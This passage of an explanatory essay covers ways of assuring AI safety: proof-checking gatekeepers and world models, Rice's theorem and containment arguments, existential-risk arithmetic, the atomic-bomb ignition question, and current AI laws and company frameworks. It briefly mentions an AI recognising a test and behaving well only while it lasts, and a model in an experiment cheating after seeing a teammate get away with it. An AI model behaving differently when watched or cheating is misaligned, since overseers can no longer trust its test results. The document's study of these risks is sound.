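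Making proofs easier can narrow the gap between model and world, because engineers can then include more in the model, such as the processor's instructions, the start-up code and what happens when memory runs out. One of the October PHP flaws arose only when a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, so a proof that assumed enough memory would have missed it. But however easy proofs become, they will not reveal that a lift's sensor is dirty. Somebody has to think of this possibility or notice it on a real lift.

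### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal verification from software to everything an AI system does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and an AI may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The researchers propose three components:

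- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

In many versions, the AI proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple "gatekeeper" program allows the action only if the proof is correct. The AI can then be as complicated as its makers like, because nobody has to prove anything about its inner workings.

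A system can count as "guaranteed safe" without making harm impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm or, in harder cases, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. They think the specification should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally decided through collective deliberation. One way to express this is a curve that sets how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen.

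Suppose a city has 10,000 lifts with two door sensors each, and its residents accept at most one accident with open doors every 50 years. In the world model, each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking in a given year, and the two fail independently. The chance that both stick in the same lift in one year is one in a million. Across 10,000 lifts, this would happen about once a century, so the verifier can certify that the lifts meet the city's standard.

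But the two sensors may share a cause of failure, as the *Titanic*'s compartments did. If a leak jams both sensors in one shaft in 10,000 each year, the city can expect one such failure every year instead of one a century, even though every step of the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover everything relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution. But engineers who have overlooked leaks will believe they have met this requirement. An estimate of the true risk therefore has to include the chance that the world model is wrong, as in Ord and colleagues' formula.

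### Making harm physically impossible

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, had set a more ambitious goal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should build machines that provably cannot do certain harmful things. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. If someone opened such a machine to tamper with it, sensors would detect this and erase the secret keys it needs to operate.

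Mathematical proof is a powerful safeguard where the harm has to pass through a machine that people control. No level of intelligence lets an AI find a valid proof of a false statement. But a proof that something is impossible applies to a model of the machine, and the model may be incomplete. For example, a proof that a chip never reveals its key may leave out the faint radio signals that a working chip gives off, and attackers have used such signals to extract keys from real devices. A superintelligent attacker would have every reason to look for such omissions.

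### What critics say about the world model

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, while the AI dangers people fear most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. He wrote that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has trillions of far more complicated cells. Measuring a particular body in enough detail to start the simulation would be another enormous task.

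Dickson also compared the proposal with the formal verification of spacecraft software. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the *Perseverance* rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land safely. By one estimate he cited, only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions comes from software.

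Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model that predicts only that a machine will stay below 50°C is enough to prove that a part rated for 60°C won't melt. They suggest that scientists could rule out infection by a virus by comparing each of its proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells and rejecting any sequence that might help a virus get in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body.

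The reply about precision works less well for DNA, though it is right in general and engineers often rely on cautious simplifications. A sequence can cause harm without entering a human cell, for example by producing a poison or killing crops. Each further danger needs its own rule, and a set of rules strict enough to cover them all might also reject most useful research.

Omohundro defends a simpler check. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesiser refuses anything else. The proof would not require a model of any biology. The list would still depend on the board's fallible scientific judgement.

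Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, complains that advocates switch between two kinds of AI. He says they call guarantees necessary because of general systems that talk to people and act in the world, but use closed, well-understood tasks to show that guarantees are feasible. He also thinks neural networks are far too complicated to reason about mathematically.

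The supporters have a good answer on neural networks, since the gatekeeper checks only what the AI proposes to do. They largely concede the other point and do not think the approach suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what is safe to say to a person. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and software, which scientists already understand well. Using it there could still reduce the danger from AI in general, for example by making it harder to break into a power station or steal a powerful model. But it would not protect people from an AI that manipulates them.

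Supporters want to monitor the AI while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the world stops matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing when he objects that a real guarantee would make this pointless. The guarantee depends on conditions, and a monitor can alert people when one of them no longer holds. Similarly, a homeowner whose kettle insulation protects only up to 3,000 volts has a reason to fit a surge alarm.

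Hatfield-Dodds wanted to see a working demonstration before taking the proposal seriously. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work towards one through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to develop a language for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use it, and try the results in industry. By late 2025, ARIA had put more emphasis on the language and the checking tools, because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that training special ones seemed less necessary. The proofs about libraries and Signal support this emphasis on the verifier. They provide much less evidence about world models, because a processor's manual describes almost exactly what each instruction does, and no such manual exists for a hospital or a power grid.

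### Rice's theorem

Other critics argue that mathematics itself rules out a guarantee. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. Unless every program has such a property or none does, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

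The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem from 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicted. Since H's result for D is wrong, H cannot exist.

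No checker can always determine whether a lift program will ever start the motor with the doors open, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program M and any input x, we can write a lift program that first runs M on x, with M disconnected from the lift, and then starts the motor with the doors open. This lift program is dangerous exactly when M eventually stops, so checking whether it is dangerous would also determine whether M stops.

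The same construction works for other properties. If a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, we can take a program Q that has it and write a new program that runs M on x and then behaves like Q. This new program has the property only if M stops. If the program that does nothing has the property, we can apply the construction to the opposite property, since a method that could decide one could decide the other.

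### Does this make safe AI impossible?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues replaced the lift's dangerous move with harm to humans and showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will harm anyone. Because a superintelligent machine could in principle run any program, they argued that no algorithm could be certain of containing it.

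The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), which combines results like Rice's with other arguments. He argues that every proof needs a verifier, which may itself have faults and so needs another verifier, and so on without end. He also points out that a system making billions of decisions would eventually make a disastrous one even if its error rate were tiny. He concludes that people cannot fully control an AI much more intelligent than they are.

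In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Jasper Yao argues that safe and highly capable AI involves a logical contradiction. According to Yao, developers train AI on examples because they cannot list every safety rule, but they would need such a list to choose the right examples. Yao adds several mathematical arguments. One is that checking whether a system is safe is a coNP-complete problem, a type for which no known method is fast in every case. Another is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would have no chance of being safe.

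Rice's theorem is true, but these conclusions about AI don't follow from it alone. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but particular programs can still be proved correct, as the lift controller, seL4 and Signal's code have been. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no single method can settle every mathematical question.

A gatekeeper can let an action through when it has a proof of safety and refuse everything else, so it doesn't have to decide every case. For example, a lift program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and start the motor with the doors open if it found one. Proving this program safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture, a problem from 1742. Without such a proof, a gatekeeper would refuse to run the program. The program may be harmless, but nobody needs a lift to be controlled this way. Alfonseca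 and colleagues' argument therefore shows that some harmless programs will fail any reliable check, but leaves open whether useful ones can pass.

Real computers also have limited memory, while Rice's theorem assumes an unlimited supply. In principle, someone could check a real computer by following it through every possible state, but there are so many states that this would take far too much computation. Yao's point about coNP-complete problems also concerns the amount of computation required, but in the worst case. Chip makers routinely verify parts of their designs with methods that would take impossibly long on the hardest problems. They can do this because the designs they make are much easier to verify.

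The argument from measure zero does not rule out choosing a safe design deliberately. If somebody picks a number at random between 0 and 10, the probability that it is a whole number is zero, but anyone can choose 7 on purpose. Engineers also choose their designs on purpose. Yao could answer that training an AI involves less deliberate choice than designing a lift, since developers adjust billions of numbers until the results look good. That is a reasonable worry about current training methods, but it does not show that safe AI is a contradiction.

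Yampolskiy's endless chain of verifiers, each needing another to check it, is an obstacle to absolute certainty, but it applies equally to bridges and arithmetic. People stop when the last verifier is simple enough to trust. The checkers for large proofs are small programs that many experts have examined, and they can be checked against one another. His point about billions of decisions is stronger. It applies to any system with a constant chance of error on each decision, however small. It doesn't apply to an error that has been proven never to happen, but it does apply if the proof only limits the error's probability, unless that limit covers the system's whole period of use.

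### Designing for proof

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets its makers' requirements. They recommend instead building AI systems from operations already proved acceptable, and forcing each system to stop after a finite number of steps. The proof would then be part of the design, so nobody would have to search for one afterwards.

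Limiting the number of steps removes the halting problem, but a program can do a lot of harm before it stops. Operations that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, such as opening a lift's doors and starting its motor. The designers therefore have to prove that their rules for combining operations preserve safety, as the conditions in the lift table do. They also have to define "acceptable" for each operation, which is easy for a motor but very hard for a sentence of advice.

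The developers of seL4 followed the same principle. They wrote prototypes that the proof team could analyse while the design was still changing, and chose features partly because they made the proof easier. The original proof covers only a single-processor version, and the kernel mostly runs without interruption, so that the team didn't have to consider every way events could overlap. Developers of large AI models, by contrast, generally train the most capable system they can and then try to find out what it does. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that such a system is safe, but its developers have no assurance that one exists or that anyone could find it.

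## Does accepting some risk make sense when a failure cannot be undone?

When nobody can prove that a technology is safe, people usually accept a small risk, watch for failures and correct what went wrong. This works only if somebody survives to make the correction. Every fatal accident is irreversible for the person who dies, but after the Iroquois Theatre fire, people could still change the exits in other theatres. An irreversible catastrophe is a harm so large and lasting that no one can recover from it and apply the lesson. Critics argue that the usual case for accepting some risk does not hold for such catastrophes.

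The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Existential Risks* (2002) that with such dangers there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee them and pay for prevention in advance. Compensation is also impossible if an accident kills everyone, because neither the victims nor the company responsible would be left. The threat of damages does little to deter the company beforehand, because it cannot lose more than it owns, however many people the accident kills.

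People also cannot spread a loss that hits all of them at once. Suppose 10,000 households each own a house worth £200,000, and each house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. About ten houses will burn that year, at a cost of £2 million, which a premium of £200 per household would cover. If a single fire destroyed all the houses, the loss would be £2 billion, and the premiums would cover a thousandth of it. If the fire also killed every policyholder and insurer, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

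Averages are also a poor guide when a failure cannot be undone. Imagine a gambler who stakes everything, round after round, on a bet with a 99% chance of a 10% profit and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each round raises the average fortune by 8.9%. Yet after 500 rounds, more than 99% of such gamblers would be ruined, and a few very rich ones would account for the high average. Humanity is more like one of these gamblers than the whole group, so it cannot count on getting the average result.

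### How small risks add up

If a catastrophe has a chance r of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − r)^n. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 years, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

If the yearly risk falls fast enough, there can be a good chance that the catastrophe never happens, even though the risk never reaches zero. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and each year's risk is 5% lower than the last, so that it is 0.95% in the second year and about 0.9% in the third. However many years pass, the yearly risks add up to no more than 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe is then about 82%.

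But the risk has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 and so on, which simplifies to 99/(99 + n). This chance is one half after 99 years and 1% after 9,801 years, and it approaches zero. In general, as long as no single year makes the catastrophe certain, people have some chance of avoiding it forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number.

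| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, 1 in 102, ... | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 5% each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Always one in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0 |

The early years matter most. In the third row, half of the total risk comes in the first 14 years. If people kept the yearly risk at 1% for 50 years before starting to reduce it, their chance of avoiding the catastrophe forever would drop from 82% to about 50%.

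These calculations assume that every year has a separate chance of disaster, which isn't true of all risks. If the laws of physics rule out a process, they rule it out every year, so a single well-understood trial may remove most of the doubt.

### Why give such risks priority?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. An unending tyranny could therefore qualify, but the two world wars do not, because humanity recovered from them. His rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any that avoids an existential catastrophe.

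Maxipok ignores how good the acceptable outcomes are. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without this government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, unless its control is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

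Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why catastrophe might be hard to avoid. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large industrial plants, but nobody knew this before doing the physics. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not have survived the discovery if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

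If each major invention had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 inventions would be about 37%. Nobody knows the true proportion, and people may learn to recognise a black ball before they finish developing it. Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually make devastation very likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. The policing he describes includes constant surveillance of everybody, which he acknowledges could itself support a permanent tyranny.

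Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that reducing existential risk should be one of humanity's highest priorities. An existential catastrophe would kill billions of living people or ruin their lives, prevent all later generations from existing or flourishing, and end what earlier ones had built. He also argued that people badly neglect the problem. The body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Bostrom's explanation is that markets supply too little protection from such risks because it benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing for it.

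Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. This was a personal judgement, because such a number cannot be calculated from accident records. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of surviving ten would be about 16%, so Ord wants people to lower the risk and keep it low.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties include a precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people disagree with this. Ben doesn't need proof that the kettle's insulation will fail before he buys a cheap residual-current device, which cuts the power when current leaks out of the circuit.

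The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, is much stronger. It says that an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand its possible harms. Other strong versions require anyone who proposes an activity to prove it safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power because of accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator that holds back a new drug may let patients die of the disease. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems workable only because people apply it to the risks they notice and overlook the others.

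Bostrom takes a similar view, despite his concern about existential risks. He thinks the principle's main insight is that people must act on the risk as they currently understand it, even if the danger later turns out to have been imaginary. He thinks stronger versions, such as those that assign the burden of proof, can easily become too simplistic.

Limiting the strong precautionary principle to irreversible catastrophes answers part of Sunstein's objection. A society that decides not to build a particle collider loses some knowledge but does not risk its own destruction, so the limited rule forbids only one of its options. Sunstein supports special precautions against the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate the probabilities, provided that governments also weigh the downsides of the precautions. But when either option could end in catastrophe, the limited rule forbids both. Some people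 think advanced AI is such a case, because it might destroy humanity but might also protect it from another catastrophe, such as an engineered disease.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build nuclear weapons, Edward Teller asked what an explosion would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If this energy made other nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell a superior, Arthur Compton. Philip Ball dates the trip to July 1943 in Nautilus, but other accounts place it in 1942.

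Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told the science writer John Horgan that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller soon agreed.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later wrote up a detailed calculation. A reaction can spread only if it heats the surrounding gas faster than the gas loses energy. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than they probably do. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough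 air to that temperature.

Their surviving report dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic test, so it may not match exactly what the physicists knew beforehand. It ends by recommending more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor. In 1979 two other American scientists calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb equal to 20 trillion tons of TNT.

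The threshold comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the calculations met this limit. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out the same mix-up in a newspaper article.

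There are good reasons to doubt the story. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe as writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was a little less absolute soon after the war. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

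Whether or not Compton set the limit of three in a million, it would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting future generations. Countries have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and at that limit the total risk would be about 0.6% if the risk of each test were independent. The risks were not independent, because the doubt was about whether ignition was possible at all. Each safe test made it less plausible that a similar one would ignite the air, although that evidence might not hold for a much larger bomb.

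Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises the physicists for checking whether the bomb was safe but criticises how they did it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people who did the checking badly wanted the bomb. They could have asked one team to make the best case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem independently. Ord thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was. In 1954 the same laboratory badly underestimated the power of its hydrogen bomb because it ignored the reactions in lithium-7.

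But the case against ignition did not depend on a single calculation. Bethe's 1946 article, reprinted in 2020, compares the material around a bomb with the inside of stars. Nuclear reactions near the bomb would be less frequent than in stars, where they are already slow. The sun, for example, would take several million years to use up its carbon if it did not keep replacing it. This argument could hold even if the physicists had made a mistake in the details of their calculation. It does not address Ord's complaint that a handful of scientists in one country decided for everyone.

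### What delay costs

Waiting for better evidence can also lead to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares creating an AI far more capable than humans to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, the average person alive now has 40 years left. If the AI gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching the AI immediately kills everyone. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

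(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If the AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The simple model compares launching the AI now with never launching it. In another version, people can wait while research makes the AI safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, but it can be much longer if the danger starts high and falls slowly. Bostrom thinks developers should often develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully.

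One reader objected that the simple model would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would still rise. Most people would reject that. The cases differ somewhat because in Bostrom's scenario everyone faces the same risk and has the same chance to benefit. But people have not agreed to take the risk, and many might refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

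The model also counts only people who are already alive. In an earlier paper, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His calculations can therefore support either moving quickly or accepting a very long delay, depending on whose lives count. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a full answer would need to consider other important factors, including existential risk.

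Even for people alive today, a short delay can be worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, at most 62 million people would die because of a year's delay, and that assumes the AI would prevent every death from its first day. This is about 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. If the work done that year reduces the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay saves more lives than it loses. If nobody learns anything that year, the delay loses lives without reducing the risk.

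Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to military programmes or less careful countries. Computers could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause. These dangers are serious, but they depend on how people design the pause, and rushing is also dangerous.

### Invented probabilities

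A different reply is that tiny probabilities can justify anything when the stakes are large enough. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people unless you pay £10. If there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real, paying prevents 1,000 expected deaths. Almost nobody thinks this is a good reason to pay, since the stranger can make up for any doubt by inventing more victims.

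The philosopher David Thorstad argues that some estimates of the value of reducing existential risk share this weakness. He points out that pessimism about risk lowers the expected value of protecting the future. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average. Eliminating all the risk in this century would raise that average only to about six, because the same danger would return in the next.

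The gain is much larger if the present is an unusually dangerous period that will end. If the risk dropped to zero after this century and humanity lasted a million years, or 10,000 centuries, eliminating this century's one-in-six risk would add about 1,667 centuries on average. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a drop and objects when people assign it a substantial probability without extensive argument.

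Richard Chappell, another philosopher, replies that the dangerous period does not need to be likely. Even if there is only a 1% chance that it is real, and a 99% chance that the risk stays constant, the expected gain is still about 18 centuries. The arithmetic is correct, but the dispute is then about whether 1% is the right probability. If the probability were one in a million, that possibility would add less than a fifth of a year. Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence that it is closer to 1%. One piece of evidence is that most people want to survive, which gives them a lasting reason to reduce the danger, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to make the stranger's threat come true.

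The case for caution can rest on people alive today. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, which would stop almost any other project. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against spending enormous sums on tiny reductions in risk than against refusing to create a risk of that size. How the 1 in 1,000 figure was estimated still matters.

### Resilience instead of prevention

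According to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate such a probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the cards, but for an AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no precise model. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

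Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out an impact. Physicists in 1942 used calculations to resolve their doubts about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control over AI a speculative risk too, and want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty.

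Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare to limit the damage from shocks, which they call resilience, than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. Restrictions are hard to enforce when the knowledge is widespread. They can also create a single point of failure, since a flaw in one dominant model would affect everybody who uses it. Resilience includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against attacks, all of which would be useful whether or not the worst fears about AI are justified. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

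Resilience cannot help people recover from a catastrophe that kills everyone, but it can prevent one by stopping a smaller shock from growing. For example, an early warning may stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic. Resilience offers much less protection against a disaster that comes without warning, and such a disaster could happen even if nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI with dangerous habits would fail in less important work before anyone trusted it with more. Organisations should test AI in this order, but the tests could miss a dangerous AI. One model in Vaid's experiment seldom cheated until it saw a teammate get away with it, so good behaviour in one setting may be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

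Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible for a reversible policy, but nobody can recall an open model after others have downloaded it.

### Certainty or a lower limit?

People can accept the objection to irreversible risk without demanding certainty. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, and the arithmetic shows that people can have a good chance of lasting safety without ever reaching zero risk. It is more practical to demand a much lower limit on risk than for ordinary accidents, stronger evidence that a technology meets it, and a chance to stop if the evidence changes.

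The limit has to cover all such risks together. Suppose people want the total risk from technology to stay below 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If ten technologies share this equally, each may carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 over the century, or about one in a million a year. HSE regards one person's risk of death as broadly acceptable below that same level. The limit should probably be lower still for an event that would kill everyone, because a total risk of 1 in 1,000 for 8.3 billion people means 8.3 million expected deaths.

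Experience cannot show that a technology's risk of catastrophe is below one in a million a year. By the rule of three, that would take about 3 million years without a catastrophe. The evidence has to come from understanding how the harm could happen, preferably with several independent arguments and an allowance for the chance that they are wrong. Where nobody has that understanding, as with much of advanced AI, a very low estimate of the risk deserves little confidence.

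The value of being able to stop a technology is easiest to see when people could survive the damage. Suppose a technology will bring £10 billion in benefits if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of causing £100 billion in damage. Launching it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or £4.5 billion on average. If waiting a year costs £1 billion but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or £8.5 billion. Now suppose people can notice any danger after launch and stop after only £5 billion of damage. Launching immediately is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5, or £9.25 billion, which is more than waiting is worth.

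The possibility of a failure that cannot be undone is a reason to introduce a dangerous technology in stages and leave any irreversible step until last. This works only if the danger becomes apparent at an early stage and someone still has the power and the will to stop. The physicists at the first atomic test had no such stage. They could not have put out a burning atmosphere, so they had to determine before the test whether the explosion could ignite it.

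## What must AI developers show about safety, and what do critics demand?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers of the most capable models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, do what they have described, and report serious incidents. Unlike aviation rules for airliners, these laws set no maximum probability of disaster, so developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

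### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act uses the language of older safety standards. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must use good design to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". The overall residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The article doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, but for most of these systems the company that makes the system does so initially.

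Developers of many systems don't have to meet this rule until 2 December 2027, because a new law postponed it from August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them when deciding whether to go ahead with a model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Each company writes its own criteria, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter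 far stricter than industry practice at the time.

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't limit how probable such an incident may be.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" similar frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The bill the legislature first passed went further and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier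 AI Developers* (2026) explains that later amendments brought it into line with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the final version lets a new state office write further rules, so New York could still become stricter.

A company could satisfy such laws and still run too large a risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the European code and partly on California's law. METR warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

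### What the companies promise

METR proposed company frameworks of this kind in 2023. In each, a developer specifies in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards to keep risk "at an acceptable level". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. The four best-known companies each describe the acceptable level in their own words.

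OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI managers assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", in the words of *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leaders can reject this advice. When Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, it promised analyses of how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels".

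In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta aimed to keep the risk of catastrophe "within tolerable levels". The framework's successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) quotes Meta as promising "acceptable levels" in the October 2026 version. ISO/IEC uses "tolerable" and "acceptable" to mean the same thing.

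Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to particular catastrophes, such as AI sabotage that makes a later global disaster much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet several of these standards but repeatedly says that it cannot give guarantees.

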